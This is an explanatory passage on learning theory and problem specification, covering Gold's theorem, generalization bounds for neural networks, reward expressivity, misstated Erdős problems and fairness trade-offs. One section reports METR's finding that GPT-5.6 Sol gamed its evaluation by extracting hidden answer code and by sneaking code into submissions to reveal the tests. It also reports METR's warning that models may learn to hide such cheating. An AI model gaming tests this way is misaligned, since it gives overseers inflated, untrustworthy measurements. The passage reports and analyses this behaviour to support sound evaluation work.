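Johnson rejects the argument but thinks several well-known objections to it fail. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon took the theorem to be about how complicated grammars are, but the difficulty comes from how the languages in a collection nest inside one another. Any single language, however complicated, is trivially learnable in Gold's sense, because a learner that always names it succeeds. Other critics complained that Gold's learner has no biases, although the theorem covers every learner, biased or not. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children predict what they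 will hear and treat a failed prediction as a sign that their rule is wrong, but Gold's opponent can also defeat a learner that does this.

Johnson himself objects that "learn" changes its meaning during the argument. Gold's theorem is about identification in the limit. When we say that children learn their language, we mean roughly that almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, acquires the language or something very similar between the ages of one and five. In this sense step 3 is true, but Gold's theorem doesn't support step 1. If "learn" means identification in the limit, the theorem supports step 1, but nobody has shown that children can do what step 3 then requires.

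Neither kind of learning implies the other. Identification is easier in one way, because it has no deadline. Johnson cites an estimate that a child needs about 4.3 million sentences. If Gold's learner had to finish within any fixed number of sentences, it could not always tell even two overlapping languages apart, because the opponent could begin with that many sentences from the overlap. Identification is harder in other ways, because the learner has to find exactly the right language, whatever order the examples come in.

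The order matters because an opponent can withhold examples, as Gold's does by repeating the number 1 until the learner names the language {1}. Suppose instead that the examples are drawn at random, and that half of them would be 1 if the language contained every positive whole number. Twenty 1s in a row would have a probability of about one in a million in that larger language, so a learner who sees them has good reason to prefer {1}. Prinz's suggestion works in this setting, provided that the learner has some idea of how often each sentence would occur if it were grammatical. In *Linguistic Nativism and the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2011), Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin make a related objection to the requirement that a learner succeed even when the examples come in a misleading order.

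Johnson concludes that the theorem has little psychological interest. He compares it to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which causes no trouble for the calculators people use. This slightly understates the theorem's importance, because it shows that any account of how children learn has to depart from Gold's model somewhere, for instance by restricting the possible languages, using frequencies, or accepting an approximate result. Innate knowledge of grammar is only one way to do this. Even a restriction on the possible languages need not be specific to language. For example, a learner that always guesses the set of examples it has received so far can never identify an infinite language, even though it was given no information about languages.

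Language models can help test whether a learner needs built-in grammar. In the BabyLM Challenge, held since 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. When given a correct sentence and a slightly altered, ungrammatical version, the best entries usually assigned the correct one a higher probability, although nobody had programmed rules of English into them. This suggests that a learner can pick up much of a grammar from positive examples. The results are weaker evidence about children, because a five-year-old speaks well after hearing far fewer words, and choosing between two sentences is easier than holding a conversation.

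### Uniform convergence

A rule may fit a sample well by luck. If 1,024 people toss coins to predict whether a bridge will be up on each of ten days, on average one of them gets all ten right. That person still has only a 50% chance of being right on the eleventh day.

The classical guarantees rule out this kind of luck through a property that theorists call uniform convergence. Write err_S(h) for the share of mistakes that rule h makes on a sample S, and err(h) for its true error. A class H has uniform convergence if, for every ε and δ above 0, some sample size is large enough that, whatever the distribution,

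Pr[ |err(h) − err_S(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Because the condition holds for all rules at once, it holds for whichever one the learner picks. The agnostic bound for the robot's 59,049 conjunctions relied on this. For yes-or-no rules, a class has the property exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and a smaller dimension means fewer examples are enough.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that, under this theory, anyone who wants a guarantee should use a simple class of rules or make the learner trade some fit for simplicity. Statisticians therefore treated a perfect fit to the training data as a warning sign.

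### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers twice, once on the correct labels and once on labels chosen at random. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing is right 10% of the time. The table gives the percentage of images that three networks classified correctly:

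| Network | True labels, training images | True labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three layers | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

Training on random labels took only moderately longer than training on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels. Networks could even fit images of random pixels.

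These results show that the classical bounds are useless for such networks. A bound based on VC dimension has to hold for every distribution, including one with random labels. With random labels, the small Inception network had no errors on the training images and an error rate of about 90% on new ones, so no valid bound on the gap between training and test error can be below about 90% for this class and sample size. With the true labels, the network's error on new images was only 14%. The simplex method also usually performs much better than its worst case.

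The training method can reach networks that fit random labels, so the good results can't be explained by saying it reaches only a small, simple part of the class. The usual techniques for discouraging overfitting don't explain them either. With two of these techniques switched on, the small Inception network classified 89.05% of new images correctly, only about three points more than without them.

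### Limits of uniform convergence

Many researchers tried to save the approach by considering only the networks that training produces from real data. They replaced the number of weights in their bounds with measures of the weights' size, such as how far training had moved them. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, computed two such bounds for networks that read handwritten digits. As the number m of training examples increased, the error on new images fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With sixteen times as much data, the error would fall to about 30% of its earlier value, while the bounds would become more than six times as large. The bounds behaved better when the training method processed more examples at a time.

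Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no choice of class helps. In their simplest example, every input has an informative part, which determines its label, and a long string of random noise. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, +1 or −1, and adds up the results. It classifies an input by comparing it with this sum. The comparison gives a score, which is positive here if it favours the right label:

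- For a training input, the informative part contributes 4. The input's own noise is in the sum and contributes about 32, for a total of 36.
- For a new input, the informative part again contributes 4, but its noise has nothing to do with the sum and contributes almost nothing. The score is about 4, so the answer is right.
- For a training input with its noise reversed, the score is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the answer is wrong.

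The learner is right about nearly all new inputs, but wrong about every input in a copy of its training sample with the noise reversed. This copy is as likely as the real sample, because the reversed noise is as likely as the original noise.

Uniform convergence lets us ignore a fraction δ of all samples, but we have to ignore the same samples for every rule. If δ is at most 1/4, at least half of the pairs formed by a sample and its reversal remain intact. In each of these pairs, the rule learned from one sample has a true error close to 0 but gets every example in the other wrong. Any uniform convergence bound must therefore be close to 1, even for a class that contains only good rules.

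Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. It had to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the network's error on new points fell. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

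They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities near the training data. Their results don't cover training methods that explicitly penalise large weights. Nor do the results contradict the theorem that links uniform convergence to learnability, because, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain why one algorithm does well on one distribution.

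### Bounds for real networks

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that researchers found neural networks puzzling because they relied on the wrong part of the theory. His general recipe is to combine a very flexible class of rules with a preference for simple ones, and he argues that decades-old theorems already cover this approach. For example, a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise.

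One such theorem changes a single step in the usual argument. For any one rule, the probability that its true error exceeds its error on n examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). The classical argument gives every rule an equal share of the allowed failure probability δ. But one can instead choose a weight P(h) for each rule before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most 1, and give rule h the share δP(h). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives a bound that holds for all rules at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

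err(h) ≤ err_S(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

A network that can be described in k bits, using a code fixed in advance, can have the weight 2^(−k), as in Solomonoff's predictor. The small Inception network has about 1.6 million parameters, which take up 53 million bits at 32 bits each. With 50,000 training images, the square root is then about 19, or 1,900%, which is useless as a bound. It would fall below 100% if the network could be compressed to about 18 kilobytes, and it would be 12% if the network could be compressed to 2,000 bits.

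Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a related method in 2017. According to Wilson, they obtained informative bounds for networks trained on real handwritten digits and vacuous ones for networks trained on noisy data, which is how a good bound should behave. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

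In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) extended the method to models with more than 800 million parameters. They trained the models in a restricted form that needs few bits to describe. Their bounds improved as the models grew, but they counted a bound as "non-vacuous" if it was better than random guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, a random guess at the next one is wrong 99.998% of the time, so a non-vacuous bound can still allow a model to be wrong about most of them.

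Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) acknowledge in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that the restricted models also wrote poor text. Their newer bounds count individual word pieces, instead of whole documents, as data. This gives a much larger sample size n, so the models need less compression, and the bounds are informative even for LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

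Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) compress models in *Requential Coding* by using a student model and a teacher model. The student proposes samples of text, and the teacher selects one for the student to train on. Anyone with the student's starting point and the same random numbers can reproduce the proposals, so the code only records which one the teacher selected. This takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for language models with billions of parameters, and these bounds tighten as models and their training data grow together. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies compression to models trained further with rewards, and counts only the bits needed to describe the change from the earlier model.

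### The dispute in 2026

Sterkenburg and colleagues agree that the networks don't refute the classical theory, because a learner that doesn't meet the conditions for the theory's guarantee may still do well. But they deny that a preference for simple rules explains the networks' success. Whether a rule counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of individual rules to good predictions as robustly as the classical theory does for simple classes of rules. They add that compression bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen code, which is a fact about the data.

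Classical bounds have a similar limitation, because a small class of rules is useful only if it contains a good one. Neither classical nor compression bounds assume that the world is simple. A compression bound follows from a network's measured training error and compressed size.

But compression bounds don't explain why training on photographs or text produces a compressible network. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias toward compressible solutions. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) proposes a different explanation of generalization, that training stores noise in directions that don't affect the network's answers on new data. The noise in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example behaves much like this. A bound can therefore show that a particular network will do well on similar data while researchers still disagree about why.

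### When new data differ from old data

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data, which is often false in practice. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, though nobody in the dispute about neural networks questions it.

Suppose the delivery robot's predictions are wrong on 10% of days. Snow falls on 2% of days, and the robot is wrong on all of them, so it is wrong on about 8% of the others. If it moves to a town where snow falls on 30% of days, its error rises to

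0.3 + 0.7 × 0.082 ≈ 36%.

The guarantee still holds for the old town. More data from that town would make the guarantee tighter but wouldn't make it apply to the new town.

Researchers can also make an assumption true by changing the question. The compression bound requires independent examples, but sentences in a document depend on each other. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues therefore treat whole documents as the independent examples. They also describe bounds for shorter passages, which they make independent by drawing them at random from a fixed collection. These bounds are valid, but they cover other passages from the same collection, not text that people write later.

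Changing the names in a task can have a similar effect to changing the town. DeepSeek-R1 solved about 40% fewer planning tasks after Corrêa and colleagues renamed everything in them, so its original score would have been a poor guide to its performance for a firm that uses unusual names for its actions.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When a theorem seems to contradict what a learner does, the cause may be a false assumption, a success criterion that is too strict, or a theorem that answers a different question. Different checks can reveal each of these:

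- To find a false assumption, test it on the case at hand. The firm can compare the robot's error on last week's trips with its error on old trips that it didn't train on. If only last week's error is high, the town has probably changed.
- To find out whether the criterion is too strict, relax it and leave everything else alone, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan did when they asked Gold's learner only to generate valid strings.
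- To find out whether the theorem answers a different question, write out which cases it covers. A VC bound covers every possible distribution, while someone who uses a network to sort photographs cares about one. Gold's theorem says that every learner fails on some language in some order, which is compatible with children succeeding on the languages and in the homes that actually exist.

Sometimes more than one change removes the conflict. Gold's learner can do better if the examples arrive at random with roughly known frequencies, or if it only has to come close to the right language. Children's success in learning to speak therefore doesn't show which of these helps them. To find out, researchers would have to vary one condition at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did when they changed only the labels. Researchers can't control everything a child hears for five years, but they can teach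 people a small artificial language, or train two copies of a model on the same sentences in different orders.

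## When the formal problem is solved and the goal is missed

Even with an accurate model of the world, a program can solve a formal problem exactly and still disappoint the people who asked for it. This can happen in at least four ways:

- The designer writes the success criterion in a language that cannot express the goal.
- The program gets a good score without achieving what the score is meant to measure.
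- The written problem differs from the one its author had in mind.
- The goal contains demands that nothing can meet together.

### Goals that no reward can express

Many researchers train machines with rewards, and some assume that rewards can express any goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives as it acts. In a Markov decision process, the reward depends on the current step but not on what happened earlier, so researchers call it a Markov reward.

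Suppose the delivery robot has two parcels and the firm wants one in the left locker and one in the right, in either order. The state records only whether the robot is holding the first parcel or the second. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for placing each parcel, the totals are:

- left, then right: r₁(L) + r₂(R)
- right, then left: r₁(R) + r₂(L)
- left twice: r₁(L) + r₂(L)
- right twice: r₁(R) + r₂(R)

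The totals for the two acceptable orders add up to the same number as the totals for "left twice" and "right twice". If both acceptable orders earn the highest possible total V, then the other two together earn 2V. Neither can earn more than V, so each earns exactly V. The robot can therefore put both parcels in one locker and still be optimal.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an example of this form. The paper defines a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions, and proves that each definition allows tasks that no Markov reward can express. Another of its examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

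The designer can fix the locker problem by including in the state which locker is already full, and then rewarding the robot for putting the second parcel in the empty one. But she has to notice that the state needs this information, because the reward function doesn't show that it is missing.

Abel and colleagues also found an algorithm that gives such a warning in polynomial time. It looks for a reward function under which all acceptable policies have the same value and any other policy that differs from one of them in a single action has a lower value. If no such function exists, the algorithm reports this. But the designer has to know the environment. A task can be expressible in each of two towns even if no single reward function works in both.

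If the firm wants one particular policy, there is always a reward that makes that policy optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives one, which is +1 whenever the robot takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. This is little help in practice, because a designer who can write down that reward already knows the policy.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, or between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can express the preference if and only if it meets five conditions:

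- Completeness: of any two options, one is preferred or both are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided that the alternative outcome is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
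- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that the first four conditions are equivalent to the existence of a utility u whose average ranks all gambles correctly. These four are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history, because the designer can then pay the agent the change in u after every step. The fifth condition makes it possible to compute the reward from the latest step alone:

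u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The locker goal violates the fifth condition because the better second step depends on the first. If the first parcel goes left, "right" is the better second step, and vice versa. The factor γ(t) can shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't change which one is better.

Other goals violate independence. Suppose the firm wants as many deliveries as possible with an average of at most one late parcel a day. Plan A delivers ten parcels a day, none of them late. Plan B delivers fourteen, two of them late, so it breaks the rule and A is better. But if the robot tosses a coin each morning to choose between the plans, it delivers twelve parcels a day on average, one of them late, which is within the limit and better than A. Under independence, mixing A with a worse plan can never improve it.

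Circular preferences may be confused, but the locker goal is sensible even though it violates the conditions of the reward hypothesis. The hypothesis therefore can't be defended by dismissing all such goals as confused. A better defence is that the designer left something out of the state, but this doesn't help with completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can encode only goals without incomparable values. If the firm has no view on how to weigh punctuality against safety, the designer will still set a trade-off between them by choosing the rewards.

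A designer with this kind of problem may adjust the rewards for weeks and find that every version either permits something unacceptable or discourages something acceptable. A quick test is to combine the first half of one acceptable solution with the second half of another. If the result is unacceptable, the state probably leaves out something that matters.

### A good score without the achievement

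A success criterion can be easy to state and still accept the wrong results. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. METR uses the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon is not how long the model itself runs.

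METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass.

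METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. To see how one set of attempts can give such different numbers, consider an invented test with ten tasks of each length:

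| Task length | Solved as asked | Cheated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The horizon is the length at which the success rate crosses 50%. Each length is four times the previous one, so we can treat the steps between them as equal distances.

- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 70% at 4 hours to 40% at 16 hours. It passes 50% two thirds of the way between them, at 4 × 4^(2/3) ≈ 10 hours.
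- If cheating counts as success, the rate is still 80% at 64 hours, so the horizon is longer than any task in the test.
- If we discard cheating, the model solves four of six tasks at 16 hours and one of three at 64 hours. It passes 50% halfway between them, at 32 hours, but this depends heavily on the three remaining attempts at the longest tasks.

The three calculations use the same model behaviour but measure different things. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual method, measures how often the model does the task as asked. This may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, which is too generous if it cheats mostly when stuck. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can satisfy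 the scoring program.

All three numbers also depend on detection, because an unnoticed cheat counts as a success under every rule. METR believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so even the number of honest solutions isn't a fixed property of the model.

METR therefore relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

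Two signs of this failure are a gap between the score and other evidence, and a score that depends heavily on how a few suspicious cases are treated. The remedy is to read what the program did, but this works less well if programs learn to hide it. METR warns that future models that misbehave less visibly may only have become better at avoiding detection.

### A theorem that answers a different question

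A proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of software tests. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is almost certainly true, but it may not be the statement someone wanted to prove.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Erdős stated some of them unclearly, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in 1997. But Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder version in 1996, which the proof did not appear to address.

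In the easier version, one chooses some whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, and tries to write every large number as a sum of their powers, using each power at most once. The chosen numbers d must be at least 3, and the fractions 1/(d − 1) must add up to at least 1. Here they do, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Because 1 is a power of every number, the list of powers begins

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, …

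With the three 1s, we can make every number up to 3. Adding the 3 extends this to 6, adding the 4 to 10, and adding the 7 to 17. No gap appears as long as each new power x is at most one more than the sum of all the earlier ones, a condition known as Brown's criterion. This always holds because, for each chosen number d, the formula for a geometric series shows that the earlier powers of d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), and summing over all the chosen numbers gives at least x − 1.

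The harder version leaves out the 1s, so the list starts with 3, 4 and 7. We can't make 5, 6 or 8, so the short argument no longer works. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, so the problem followed from Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof.

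Nobody knows for certain which version Erdős meant in 1997. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem. He also noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that it had been overlooked. In that case, the easier version may have been what Erdős wanted to ask.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues show how common this failure can be. They ran Aletheia, a mathematics system built on Google's Gemini, on 700 of the problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose, and another part of the system selected the promising ones. Of the 200 selected answers that mathematicians could classify as right or wrong, 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 addressed the intended problem. Eight of those 13 problems already had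 solutions in the literature.

The other 50 correct answers solved problems that Erdős probably did not mean. Most often, Aletheia had used the wrong meaning of a technical term, because nobody had given it the conventions that Bloom's site uses. Some statements contained copying errors, and for problem 75 the mistake was in Erdős's own paper. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification can't detect any of these errors.

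The meaning of a single word can change the answer to a problem. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes an AI system's work on part of problem 741, which mentions the "density" of a set. The system disproved the statement for one meaning of density and proved it for another. The problem is still open for a third meaning.

AI systems also solve problems that are stated correctly. Adamczewski and Bloom list three famous problems that AI systems have solved, including the unit distance conjecture, and call this a watershed. For their own test, they tried to prevent misstatements. Bloom chose 68 open problems, and where one was ambiguous, he picked the question that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. He also reviewed the Lean statements a program had produced. The best of five AI systems solved 3% of the problems on a budget of $300 each.

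A surprisingly easy solution is the usual sign that a problem was misstated. It is only a reason to look more closely, though, since some problems stay open for decades just because nobody has tried them.

### Demands that conflict

Sometimes each part of a goal is clear and sensible, but no solution can satisfy them all. Suppose a lender uses a program to flag applicants who are likely to miss a payment, and wants it to treat two groups equally. In group A, 50% of people would miss a payment, and in group B, 20% would. The program has the same precision in both groups: 75% of the people it flags would really miss a payment. It also has the same detection rate, since it flags 60% of those who would miss one. For 1,000 people in each group, this gives:

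| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss a payment | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of these) | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged in total (correct flags / 0.75) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would pay on time | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A reliable payer in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. In general, if p is the share of people who would miss a payment, v the precision and d the detection rate, then

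false-positive rate = d × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

If d and v are the same in both groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must also differ, unless the program's flags are all wrong or all correct. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, during a dispute about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability. They wanted the probabilities to be accurate within each group, so that among people with a score of 30%, for example, 30% miss a payment. They also wanted future defaulters to have the same average score y in both groups, and reliable payers the same average score x. If the scores are accurate, the average score in a group equals p, so

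py + (1 − p)x = p, and therefore (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

For group A this means x = 1 − y, and for group B it means 4x = 1 − y. Both hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the program predicts perfectly.

These theorems don't determine which fairness demand the lender should drop, and it can still satisfy some of them together. For instance, it could equalise the false-positive rates by wrongly flagging another 120 people in group B, but precision there would fall to 120/280 ≈ 43%, and nobody would be better off. Better predictions do more good. At 95% precision, the false-positive rates would be about 3.2% and 0.8%, so the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 2.4.

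The theorems also take the prediction target as given. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes how a bank might turn "creditworthiness" into the probability of missing a payment. But if people in group A are paid irregularly, they may miss more payments than people in group B and still repay their loans as often. If the program predicted full repayment instead, p would be the same in both groups and the conflict would disappear.

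*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team to examine how such choices are made. They found that the choice of target is rarely obvious, and that a team can adopt one formulation even when another seems ethically preferable. They argue that whether people consider a project fair often depends as much on how the team formulated the problem as on the resulting model. A study of one team can't show how common this is, but it does show that checking only the finished model can miss an important decision the team made when formulating the problem.

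In 2019 Andrew Selbst and colleagues argued more generally that no formula captures the full meaning of fairness, because fairness depends on context and procedure, and people can legitimately dispute what it requires. For example, an applicant may reasonably want to hear the reasons for a refusal and appeal against it, but no combination of error rates measures whether they can.

The best reply is that an unstated criterion is harder to contest. A loan officer who relies on her own judgement also has a false-positive rate in each group, but applicants can't examine a rule she has never written down. With the lender's formula, they can at least calculate what it will do and object. This reply works only if the lender publishes the formula and people can get it changed. It supports writing down a criterion for error rates without claiming that it is all there is to fairness.

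A designer can recognise conflicting demands when every attempt to equalise one rate makes another more unequal. She should then look for a proof that the demands are incompatible before spending more time on the program.

### Checks before and after solving

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) explains why asking the firm whether it has mentioned everything it wants often fails. The paper calls a stated goal misaligned if some sequence of actions would achieve it without achieving the true goal. In its example, someone asks a robot for a cup of tea, and the robot uses old, low-quality leaves from the bottom of a cupboard. Asking "Is that all?" would not have helped, because people don't list conditions that they can't imagine anyone violating, such as that the tea should contain water.

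One suggestion is for the robot to ask the user for a sample plan instead. The user might tell it to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb, but it can work out that the user expects to end up with tea made from good leaves and the ladder by the cupboard. It can then ask which of these matter. This method assumes that the robot knows what the user believes about it, which may be hard to find out.

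Before solving, a designer can also:

- combine parts of acceptable solutions and see whether the results are still acceptable;
- look for the easiest way to satisfy the written problem, and ask someone who knows the subject whether that would count;
- try the demands together on a small table of invented numbers, as with the two groups of borrowers;
- decide how to count rule-breaking before seeing any results.

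After solving, she can:

- confirm that the program solved the agreed problem, as the proof checker in Adamczewski and Bloom's test does by requiring the proved statement to be identical to a trusted copy;
- read how the program succeeded, starting with the cases where it did better or finished sooner than expected;
- recalculate the result under other reasonable scoring rules, and report all the results if they differ;
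- compare the result with an outcome that the program was not trying to improve, such as whether flagged borrowers eventually repay;
- show the firm some actual solutions, including the strangest ones, and ask whether it would accept them.
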